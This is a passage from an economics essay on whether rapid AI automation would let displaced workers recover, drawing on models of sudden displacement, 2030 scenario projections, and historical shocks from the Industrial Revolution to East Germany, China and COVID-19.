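In the early period, employment in the exposed occupations grew quickly, with clear gains by 1920, and relative wages changed little. Older and younger workers contributed about equally to the growth. After 1980, relative wages in the exposed occupations rose fast, but for the first two decades employment grew no faster there than elsewhere. Employment began to grow faster there after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers, since older workers in other occupations did not move into the exposed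 ones.

Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skill specificity, meaning how much the skills in the growing jobs differ from those that other workers already have. They found that the tasks in manufacturing occupations in 1900 were closer to those in other occupations than the tasks in ICT-intensive occupations were in 1980. A man used to physical work could learn to run a machine fairly quickly, but a 50-year-old factory worker in 1985 could not easily become a scientist.

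In their model, this slows the whole transition. When a technology makes one kind of work permanently more productive, employers want more people to do it and the pay rises. If existing workers have suitable skills, some of them move into these jobs, which holds the pay down. If they don't, the pay stays high for longer, which gives young people a strong reason to acquire the skills. Employment in that work then grows only as new generations replace old ones.

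Filling jobs that only new workers can learn takes a long time. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers are new each year. Suppose an economy needs to move 10 percent of its workforce into such jobs. This takes 4 years if every new worker chooses those jobs, and 16 years if a quarter of them do.

Adão and colleagues' model reproduces both historical patterns when they change only how readily existing workers respond to higher pay. For the ICT period, they assume no response. If existing workers instead supplied 3 percent more labour to the growing jobs in response to a 1 percent rise in relative pay, the welfare loss from slow adjustment would be a third smaller. When adjustment is slow, most of the gains from the technology go to later generations.

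This evidence covers only two periods, and other events could have affected them. The World Wars and the Great Depression also changed demand for factory work, though Adão and colleagues report similar conclusions when they measure exposure by how much electricity each industry used. They also track growing occupations rather than displaced workers, so their results show how fast new jobs fill but not what happens to people whose old jobs disappear.

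The ICT period gives reason to doubt the reassuring argument, because a technology can spread for twenty years without older workers moving to the jobs it favours. If AI reduces office work and leaves more demand for electricians and nurses, the skills gap could be at least as wide as it was then. An electrician's apprenticeship takes about four years, and a nurse needs a degree and a licence. AI might shorten training by making unfamiliar work easier to learn, but licensing rules and the need for supervised practice limit the time this could save.

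### When steady progress removes jobs all at once

The examples so far take the pace of job losses as given. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, shows that steady improvement in AI need not lead to steady job losses. The pace depends on whether AI replaces people inside firms or replaces the firms that employ them.

In the model, people and AI systems differ in competence (how well they do particular tasks) and coordination (how well they work with others). Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its members get in each other's way. The supply of human skills is fixed, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI system as it is willing to pay for.

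The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Each product needs both skills, so a weak score in one holds the whole product back. A coder or writer working alone has an overall competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each reaches 5. An AI system that scores 3 on both tasks therefore outperforms every specialist working alone but not a good team. This is one reason AI can beat people on tests without taking their jobs.

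Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in small steps and track how many specialists keep their jobs. In one version, the AI already coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators, and its task scores rise from 3 to 3.4. People and AI work in the same firm, which gradually replaces its specialists until none are left when the score reaches about 3.3. In the other version, the AI's task scores stay at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, when all twelve lose them.

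In general, whether employment falls gradually or suddenly depends on whether firms that mix people and AI do better than firms that use only one. If they do, because people and AI have different strengths, employment falls gradually as the best mix changes. If they do worse, for example because the AI is both more skilled and better at coordinating, human-only and AI-only firms compete for the same customers. People then keep their jobs until AI-only firms produce more per dollar, at which point no human-only firm can stay in business.

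In the model, pay falls before jobs suddenly disappear. Suppose an AI copy costs $1 an hour, people won't work for less than $1 an hour, and a human firm makes 12 units per worker. Competition sets the hourly human wage at $1 times human output per worker, divided by AI output per copy. People therefore earn $1.50 an hour if AI firms make 8 units per copy, $1.20 at 10 units, and $1 at 12 units. Nobody has lost a job by then, but everybody does after the next small improvement in AI. In an industry like this, falling pay would be a much better warning than the unemployment rate.

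This result weakens the argument that governments can wait for job losses to appear and then respond. But the break would be less sharp in reality than in the model. The general result assumes that all workers are of one type and have the same minimum acceptable wage. Real firms have different costs, long contracts and loyal customers, so they would fail over several years rather than all at once. The model also isn't tied to calendar time, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will cross such a threshold in two years or twenty. Imas and colleagues stress that their results are not forecasts.

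They think today's AI systems coordinate poorly, citing tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because of miscommunication, lost information or unchecked results. Online freelancing, where people work alone and coordination matters little, may be the closest current case to sudden displacement. Job postings and earnings there fell after AI tools arrived. Large companies may be harder to displace, but in one of the model's paths, employment falls slowly inside mixed firms at first, then collapses as AI gets better at coordinating.

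### A model of the American economy in 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published a scenario model by Korinek, Jones and three co-authors that combines many of these mechanisms with the growth theory behind the first two premises. The paper describes three scenarios for 2030 and assigns no probabilities to them. Anthropic again has a commercial interest in the subject, though the paper presents its authors' views, not the company's.

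As in the weak-links model, output comes from many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, here with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. When AI automates a task, capital performs it instead of labour. Only knowledge workers, about 62 percent of employees, are directly exposed to this. Other occupations, such as construction and care work, are assumed to be safe from AI until 2030.

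Three things in the model adjust slowly:

- Capital. Firms need more computers and other equipment to automate tasks, but the supply rises only 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what owners can charge for it. Until supply catches up, owners keep part of the gain.
- Wages. When demand for knowledge workers falls, their pay closes only half the gap to its new market level each year. In the meantime, firms want fewer of them than are available. They first leave vacancies unfilled when people quit, and then lay people off.
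- Moves between occupations. An unemployed knowledge worker who looks for other kinds of work is much less likely to get a given job than someone with experience of it.

The scenarios differ both in how much AI can do and in how badly it disrupts work.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
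| How often people or firms use AI for those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 17 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |

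The tasks here are those people did before AI, weighted by pay. All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI doing or assisting about 1.4 percent of this work. The 17 percent in the last row matches how Americans normally change occupations. Korinek and colleagues chose the lower values because managers and professionals rarely leave knowledge work even in normal times, and because moving should be harder when many people try it at once. They had no data on mass displacement by AI to base these numbers on.

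The productivity calculation is close to Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, it multiplies labour's share of income (60 percent), the share of tasks affected (30 percent), the rate of use (40 percent) and the gain (57 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms), which gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because the capital stock also grows by 14 percent.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
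|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Jobs in knowledge work, change since mid-2026 | −0.5 percent | −3.9 percent | −21.5 percent |
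| Pay in knowledge work, compared with no AI | +0.4 percent | −0.3 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Pay in other work, compared with no AI | +1.1 percent | +5.9 percent | +33.6 percent |
| Labour share of income | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

The modest scenario would be hard to tell apart from an economy without AI, and the substantial one resembles a strong boom with some trouble for office workers. On these numbers, the third premise holds even under a fairly large technological change. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page based on the paper, reports that in the substantial scenario, knowledge work loses positions equal to 2.5 percent of all workers by 2030. Of that 2.5 percent, 1.8 percent have already moved to other occupations and 0.7 percent still need to.

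In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, or about 19 million people in a labour force of 160 million, compared with 6 million in normal times. Knowledge work loses about 5.5 times as many jobs as in the substantial scenario, but unemployment rises about ten times as much. Most people who lose knowledge jobs in the substantial scenario find other work, but fewer than half do in the extreme one. Part of this difference comes from the assumption that moving to other work is harder. The comparison still shows how the reassuring argument could hold for moderate displacement and fail for displacement a few times larger.

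The gap in pay also arises because workers change occupations slowly. A richer economy has more demand for builders, nurses and electricians, but former office workers can't quickly move into these jobs, so the people already in them earn a third more than they would without AI. Total pay for all workers is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the gains would be large enough to compensate knowledge workers, but the model has no mechanism for doing so.

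In Anthropic's extreme scenario, knowledge workers' wages in 2030 are more than 10 percent lower than they would be without AI. Because wages would have kept rising without AI, their pay is only slightly lower than in mid-2026, although many more of them have no job.

Because every scenario ends in 2030, the larger changes are also the faster ones, so the results don't separate the effect of speed from that of size. Retirement gives a rough idea of how much speed matters. If knowledge work lost 21.5 percent of its jobs over 30 years, it would shrink by 0.8 percent a year, which retirement at 3 percent a year could easily cover. If it lost the same share between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, retirement would cover less than half of the loss.

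Most of that loss would also come late. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so steady employment figures in 2026 are equally consistent with the extreme and modest scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and used the answers as inputs to the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher and unemployment at 4.6 percent. Respondents typically expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal search. These public expectations are weak evidence about what will happen.

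### How much the results depend on wages and capital

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different speeds of wage adjustment.

| Time for knowledge workers' pay to close half the gap to its market level | Their pay, compared with no AI | Their unemployment rate | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| One year (the main version) | −11.5 percent | 17.9 percent | 11.9 percent |
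| About seven years | +2.8 percent | 24.0 percent | 15.2 percent |

If pay adjusts immediately, unemployment is lower than it was before AI, but knowledge workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. Displaced workers can therefore find other work and still see their living standards fall sharply, so employment alone is too weak a test of the third premise.

The supply of capital matters just as much for average pay. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If firms can get as much equipment as they want at the old price, the average wage is 30.1 percent higher. If the supply of equipment rises only 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in its price, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower, even though GDP is 21 percent higher. When equipment is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and they receive the gain that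 would otherwise raise wages.

The speed of displacement could matter even if every displaced worker found a job immediately, because capital takes time to build. Over decades, firms can build as much equipment as they need, and in standard theory most of the gains then go to workers. Over three or four years, data centres and power supplies may not keep up, and workers may gain less. Korinek and colleagues assume a higher supply of capital than past saving would suggest, because companies can finance computing equipment worldwide and build it in a year or two. If chips or electricity prove harder to expand, the main version of their model is too optimistic about wages.

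Even a moderate technology can hurt workers in this model. Korinek and colleagues combined the AI from the substantial scenario with the disruption and scarce capital from the extreme scenario. In that case, GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income was lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

### What the scenarios leave out

The model understates the harm from displacement because it leaves several things out. Displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new group, whereas real ones usually start on less. In the model, spending cuts by laid-off workers don't put other people out of work, so it cannot produce a self-reinforcing recession. It also has no financial crises and assumes no rapid progress in robots. With capable robots, the builders and care workers who gain most in the extreme scenario would face competition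 too, and former office workers would have fewer occupations to move into.

Other omissions may make the model too pessimistic. The scenarios include no policy response, such as support for retraining. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed the paper doubted that AI-exposed occupations would shrink at all, since cheaper services can attract enough new customers to keep everyone employed. The model limits this effect by assuming that demand for a task grows by only half the percentage that its price falls. Demand for legal advice or software might grow far more than that, which would make the displacement smaller from the start.

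Reviewers also disagreed about the range. Some considered the extreme scenario closer to a thought experiment, while others thought even the modest one understated what the data show. More than one argued that AI could speed up research far more than the model allows. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030, because any feedback from AI research to better AI has to be built into the assumptions about what AI can do. A feedback loop like the one in the fastest growth models could therefore make the extreme scenario's assumptions come true sooner, but the model provides no way to estimate how likely that is.

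## What past shocks show about recovery

Displaced workers who find new jobs usually earn less than before, often for many years. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured the loss in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), using Pennsylvania pay records from 1974 to 1986. They picked people who had spent at least six years with one employer and left while it was shedding 30 percent or more of its staff, then compared them with similar people who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' pay began to fall about three years before they left and dropped steeply when they did. More than five years later, they still earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise.

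In the tax example, a lasting 25 percent loss would reduce the $12 billion of extra goods and services to $9 billion. The country would still gain overall, but each preparer would be $15,000 a year poorer. The typical displaced worker probably loses less than 25 percent, because Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in deep trouble at the time and long-serving workers have more to lose than recent hires.

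The loss also depends on how many other people are looking for work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), used Social Security records to follow men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs. Over 20 years, with later losses discounted, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. For someone who earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 or $168,000. This is some of the best evidence that the crowding in search models is real. But recessions also reduce the number of openings, so competition between job seekers can't explain the whole difference.

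Earnings losses also vary between countries. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied the same method to seven European countries in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023). Displaced workers lost about three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal as in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because southern Europeans were less likely to find another job at all.

### The China shock

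The China shock was the surge of Chinese manufactured goods into rich countries in the 1990s and 2000s. It was a change in trade, but a worker who makes chairs is in much the same position whether the cheaper chairs come from a machine or from abroad. China's share of the manufactured goods Americans bought rose from 2.0 percent in 2000 to 7.9 percent in 2007, then levelled off. MIT's *Q&A* with the economist David Autor puts the American losses at 1 million manufacturing jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall by 2011. The overall loss was less than 2 percent of national employment, spread over more than a decade.

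Most economists expected the labour market to absorb a shock of this size easily, as people moved to other industries and other towns. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this by comparing commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They measured each zone's exposure by how much imports from China had grown in the industries that employed its people. Those imports might also have risen because American demand changed, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the growth that came from China. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) reports that manufacturing employment, overall employment rates and income per person were still lower in the more exposed zones in 2019, nearly a decade after the shock had levelled off.

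A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers through payroll, tax and census records, so it could separate a place's recovery from that of the people who lived there. The table compares a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average with an average zone.

| Change since 2000, per 100 working-age residents in 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
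|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job, in percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

The 1.4 manufacturing jobs lost were roughly one in seven. By 2019 the exposed zones had more than replaced these jobs, but their working-age population had grown faster than employment, so a smaller share of it was working. Most of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, which mainly hired immigrants in their first American job and young adults who had been children in 2000.

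The original factory workers did worse than their towns. Their employment rate fell by about 1 percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, but many of them now worked in lower-paying industries. Manufacturing had paid unusually well. In 2000, 46 percent of its workers were among the top third of American earners, compared with 31 percent of workers outside manufacturing. Workers who started with low pay lost the most, largely because they no longer moved up into well-paid jobs. Exposure to Chinese imports also made the factory workers less likely to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what standard models predict.

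Autor and colleagues can only compare more exposed places with less exposed ones, so their method would miss any effect of cheap imports that raised or lowered employment everywhere by the same amount. But the comparison leaves little doubt that the adjustment hurt the people who lost their jobs. The third premise of the reassuring argument held for the number of jobs, though only after more than ten years, and it mostly failed for those workers.

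The outcome also depended on what a country sold to China and bought from it. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because their exports to China grew strongly. In Japan, the areas most exposed to Chinese imports gained jobs, since many of those imports were parts that local factories needed.

### Telephone operators

Until the 1920s, an operator connected almost every American telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were operators. The telephone company AT&T then began to replace them with mechanical switches and dial telephones. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated each city's changeover using company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages. A city took two or three years to prepare, but the changeover itself took minutes, and the number of young operators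 there fell by 50 to 80 percent.

The loss of these jobs did not measurably change the chances of working for young women who entered the labour market afterwards. Many became typists and secretaries for similar pay, and others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross think local firms found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no sign that wages had to fall for this to happen, though wage data from the period are limited.

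The women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on a genealogy website to follow them between censuses, even when they changed their names at marriage. They compared these women with operators in cities that had not yet switched and with similar women in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Former operators of any age who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less.

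Conditions were close to ideal for the displaced operators. Up to 40 percent of operators quit each year anyway, few were far into a career, and nearby offices wanted people with the same clear speech and neat handwriting. Even so, the older operators ended up worse off. The recovery for younger women was also weaker in manufacturing cities, which had fewer offices, and during the Great Depression, when employers everywhere were hiring less.

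Nationwide, the change was slow. About 32 percent of telephones in AT&T's system had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last switchboards for local calls closed only in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that AT&T had built so much of its business around its operators that it had to reorganise before it could replace them. The labour market therefore absorbed sudden job losses one city at a time. Nobody knows how it would have responded if every American city had switched in the same year.

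### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

The British Industrial Revolution was far slower, but wage earners may still have waited two generations for their share of the gains. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compares output per worker with average real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46 percent | +12 percent |
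| 1840 to 1900 | +90 percent | +123 percent |

He named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. On these figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 turned 45 with the average wage no higher. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late 1700s to around half in the mid-1800s.

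Allen explains this with a version of Solow's growth model in which only property owners save. The new technology needed a lot of machinery, which took decades to build. In the meantime capital was scarce, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. Owners invested much of this profit, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. Scarce capital similarly holds down wages in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain, all of which made food expensive.

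Historians dispute the pause itself. Gregory Clark's figures show faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen's, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds neither of Clark's series convincing. Much of the disagreement is about the cost of living, because whether real wages rose or fell depends on estimates of what bread, rent and cloth cost. Nicholas Crafts, whose output estimates Allen uses, concluded in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* that labour's share of income changed little and that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The pause is therefore weaker evidence that technology can hold down everyone's wages for decades than its fame suggests.

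The evidence on particular trades is firmer. By the usual estimates, Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and about 40,000 by 1850. Their pay had fallen by more than half since the early 1800s, and many kept weaving because they had no better option. Thirty years should have been long enough for the trade to shrink through retirement, but young people and migrants kept joining after pay had begun to fall. Gradual change protects workers only if people can see it coming and have other work to move into.

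### Two fast recoveries

The strongest historical case for the reassuring argument is the United States after the Second World War, where official unemployment averaged 3.9 percent in both 1946 and 1947 despite a rapid demobilisation. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in mid-1945 to 1.6 million two years later, and the 10.5 million who left made up about 16 percent of the country's labour force. The government cancelled most war contracts at the same time, which put millions of factory workers out of their jobs too. Paul Samuelson, later a Nobel laureate, had warned in 1943 that a hasty demobilisation could bring the worst unemployment any economy had ever seen.

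Total output fell by almost 12 percent in 1946, but most of the lost output was weapons. Families had earned good wages for four years with little to spend them on, since carmakers had stopped making cars for civilians in early 1942. They had large savings and wanted cars, stoves and houses, and the factories and workers that had made these things before the war could make them again. Veterans had a legal right to their old jobs. The GI Bill paid them $20 a week for up to a year while they looked for work, and paid for millions of them to study or train, so fewer were looking for work at the same time.

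Low unemployment hid some of the losses, because unemployment figures leave out anyone who has stopped looking for work. More than two million women left the labour force between 1945 and 1946. Some wanted to, but in a federal Women's Bureau survey of ten centres of war production near the end of the war, about three quarters of the women working there planned to keep working. The later pay of the men and women from the war plants is largely unknown, because no study followed them as Autor and colleagues followed factory workers.

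The COVID-19 closures were even faster. American employers cut about 22 million jobs between February and April 2020, or 14 percent of the total, and unemployment rose from 3.5 to 14.8 percent. By the middle of 2022, employment and the unemployment rate had returned to their pre-pandemic levels. After the financial crisis of 2008, employment took more than six years to recover from a smaller fall.

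Most people who were out of work early in the pandemic still had jobs to return to. In April 2020, nearly four in five of the unemployed told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that their layoff was temporary. A closed restaurant still had its recipes and customers, so the cook could go back when it reopened. Federal aid of about $5 trillion kept many households and employers solvent in the meantime. A tax preparer displaced by new technology has no such job to return to.

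But the pandemic also included a smaller shock that is closer to displacement. The number of people who had lost a job permanently rose from 1.3 million in February 2020 to about 3.8 million that September, then fell nearly back to normal by early 2022. The economy absorbed roughly 2.5 million extra job losers in about 18 months, much faster than the two-year average search in the earlier example. It did so during an extraordinary hiring boom, and few of these workers' occupations had become obsolete.

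### East Germany and the end of communism

On 1 July 1990, East Germany adopted West Germany's currency and opened its market to West German firms. Output fell by around a third within two years, and employment fell from about 9.7 million in 1989 to roughly 6.5 million by 1993. Hundreds of thousands of people over 55 went into early retirement. Unemployment in the east peaked near 20 percent in 2005 and fell below 7 percent by 2019, when someone who was 45 in 1990 was already past retirement age.

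High wages made the collapse worse. The government converted them at one western mark for each eastern mark, though the eastern currency had been worth much less in trade, and unions then negotiated large raises. In *East Germany in from the Cold* (1991), George Akerlof, Andrew Rose and colleagues calculated that only about 8 percent of industrial workers were in enterprises that could cover even their running costs at world prices. They proposed wage subsidies so that firms could keep workers while productivity caught up. Instead, the west sent the east around 4 percent of western output every year, mostly for pensions, benefits and public services. These transfers prevented widespread poverty but did not preserve many jobs.

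Other communist countries also reformed quickly, but without a rich partner to pay for it. Poland freed most prices in January 1990. Its output fell by about 18 percent in two years and unemployment reached 16 percent, but by 1996 output was back above its 1989 level, sooner than anywhere else in the region. Russia freed prices two years later, lost around 40 percent of its output by 1998 and didn't regain it until about 2007. The official figures exaggerate these falls because they include lost production of shoddy goods that nobody would have chosen to buy and omit unreported sales by new private businesses. The fall in Russian men's life expectancy, from almost 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, is harder to attribute to flawed statistics.

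In *Disorganization* (1997), Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer suggested one reason for such deep falls in output. Under central planning, a tractor factory might have had a single supplier for each part. Once suppliers could sell to anyone, one might find a better customer and leave the factory without axles. The whole line would then stop, even though everyone involved would have gained from keeping it going. They found that output fell further for goods with more complicated supply chains. The axle is a complement of the kind that makes a bad shock so damaging in Baqaee and Farhi's work.

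Economists still argue about whether slower reform would have done better. Supporters of gradual reform point to China, which kept its planned economy running and let a market grow beside it. Farms and factories still had to deliver a quota at the planned price but could sell anything extra at the market price. *Reform without Losers* (2000), by Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, argues that this left no one worse off, because people kept what they had under the plan while new businesses created jobs. Philippe Aghion and Blanchard had already argued in *On the Speed of Transition in Central Europe* (1994) that a government that closes state firms too fast has to tax new private firms more heavily to pay for unemployment benefits, so those firms hire fewer people.

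Jeffrey Sachs, who advised Poland and Russia, and Wing Thye Woo replied in 1994 that China had an easier task. About 70 percent of its workers were farmers, so new factories could hire them without old ones having to close. Most Russians already worked for the state, in firms that had to shrink. Ukraine reformed slowly, and its output still fell by more than half. Countries that started in better condition often found it easier to reform quickly, so speed doesn't fully explain why the fast reformers did better. These comparisons don't establish how fast a government should reform, but China's method suggests that people lose less when new jobs appear before the old ones disappear.

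### Why some recoveries went well

| Case | Size | Speed | Who lost most | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Industrial Revolution | Most wage earners, if there was a pause | About 60 years | Hand weavers and other craft workers | Wages kept up with output after about 1840 |
| US telephone operators | 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women | Minutes in one city, about 60 years nationally | Operators over 25 | No fall in employment for later cohorts; incumbents still behind after ten years |
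| Mass layoffs, Pennsylvania | 30 percent or more of a firm's staff | A few years | People with long service | Incomplete after more than five years |
| China shock, US | Under 2 percent of jobs | About ten years | Low-paid factory workers | Local job numbers after more than ten years; workers' earnings not fully by 2019 |
| US demobilisation | 16 percent of the labour force, plus war workers | Two years | Women in war work | Almost immediate |
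| COVID-19, US | 14 percent of jobs | Two months | Low-paid service workers | About two years |
| East Germany | A third of jobs | About three years | Older workers | More than 15 years |
| Poland | 18 percent of output | Two years | Workers in state industry | About six years for output, longer for jobs |

Speed alone does not explain how well recovery went in these cases, which is a problem for the argument that fast change must be worse. Demobilisation and the pandemic were among the largest and fastest shocks and had the best recoveries, while the China shock was small and gradual but did lasting damage.

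Employment probably recovered well after 1945 and 2020 because people could return to work they already knew how to do. A welder who had built tanks for three years went back to building cars, and a cook went back to the same kitchen. In the China shock and East Germany, the old work was gone for good, so workers had to find new occupations and employers had to create the jobs, which takes years. East Germany lost a third of its jobs in three years and needed a generation to recover, which suggests that speed matters when the loss is permanent. Automation that replaces workers is designed to be permanent, so 1945 and 2020 are poor guides to its effects.

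Strong demand also helped in both good cases. In 1945 people had savings and wanted things they had been unable to buy, and in 2021 they had government money to spend after a year of cancelled plans. AI could create strong demand too if it makes many people richer. In the extreme scenario for 2030, though, nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and it is uncertain how much they would spend and whose work they would spend it on.

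Skills explain much of the contrast between telephone operators and factory workers. A telephone operator could become a typist in a few months, but a sewing-machine operator needed years of training to become a nurse. Older workers largely stayed out of the growing computer-intensive occupations after 1980 for the same reason. Telephone operators also worked in nearly every city, so only a small share of each city's people needed new work. Furniture and textile factories were close together, and when they closed, local shops lost customers and the town had few other employers. Office work is spread widely and is most common in large cities with many kinds of employer, which should make AI easier to absorb than the China shock. But because the work is so widespread, a laid-off accountant could not escape a general fall in demand for accountants by moving.

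Governments have spent heavily in both good and bad recoveries. They did so in the pandemic, when everyone expected the loss of work to be temporary, and in East Germany, where it persisted. Transfers can protect people's living standards while they look for work, but they can't supply the jobs. The GI Bill did more than most such programmes because, partly by luck, it paid for education just before employers began to want more educated workers.

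These comparisons rest on about eight cases that differ in many ways. Researchers also measured them differently. Some tracked individuals for decades, but the evidence on demobilisation, the best case, is mostly national averages, which would have made the China shock look mild too. Demobilisation might look worse if researchers had tracked the women who worked in war plants.

None of these cases involved wide automation of cognitive work within a few years. The operators are the closest match, because machines took over work that required skill and attention, but they were a small group and the change took decades. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the United States loses knowledge jobs equal to about 13 percent of all its jobs in three and a half years. That is slightly smaller than the demobilisation shock and less than half the East German loss, but as in East Germany, the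 jobs would not come back. East Germany is also an imperfect match, because it changed its currency, its laws and the ownership of its firms all at once, and lost its markets to established competitors next door.

In several of these cases, displaced workers or their children also moved into work that machines could not yet do, much of it in offices. For example, young women who would have become telephone operators learned to type instead. If AI takes over office work broadly, it will shrink a sector that absorbed many of the people displaced by earlier machines. None of the recoveries in the table took place after such a loss of office work.

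## Whether fast automation can reduce spending and strain credit

The fourth premise of the reassuring argument is that spending and credit hold up while workers move. Strong demand helped the fast recoveries after 1945 and 2020. Automation could weaken demand if it takes income from people who spend most of what they earn. The feared sequence goes like this:

1. Firms replace staff with AI to cut costs.
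2. Total wages fall.
3. People who lost their jobs spend less, and people who fear losing theirs save more.
4. Shops, airlines and builders sell less.
5. These firms cut costs too, partly by replacing more staff, so wages fall again.
6. Households and companies miss payments on loans that looked safe when their incomes did. Lenders take losses and lend less, which reduces spending further.

Automating may be sensible for each firm. A hotel chain that replaces its bookkeepers saves their whole salaries and loses only the small amount they would have spent on its rooms. Other firms lose the rest of the spending that the bookkeepers cut.

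### A scenario that moved the stock market

The best-known version is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published with the investor Alap Shah on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2 percent, share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak, and labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years.

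The trouble starts in software, where clients demand discounts because they can now write their own programs, or threaten to. Software companies that charge per user also lose a licence whenever a client lays someone off. They respond by cutting their own staff and spending some of the savings on AI. Other firms do the same, and a typical one cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers. High earners live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in the statistics.

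In the memo, credit then amplifies the fall. Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks or the bond market, have lent heavily to software firms. When those firms default, many of the losses reach life insurers that invested customers' annuity savings in the loans. The $13 trillion in mortgages is a larger worry, but by the end of the memo those loans are only under strain.

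On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent, though Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) also mentions uncertainty about tariffs. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM's shares fell 13 percent and those of three software companies fell more than 9 percent each. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first AI sell-off partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But investors were already nervous. *Friday the 13th brings global selloff in stocks and gold* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 had fallen 1.57 percent eleven days earlier, as traders sold shares exposed to AI. The falls are weak evidence for the spiral, because software companies could lose their pricing power without a recession.

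In the memo, unemployment and labour's share of income end up close to their levels in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030. But GDP is shrinking in the memo, while in that scenario it is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Much of the difference arises because Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out the drop in demand when workers lose wages and buy less from other firms.

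### The standard reply

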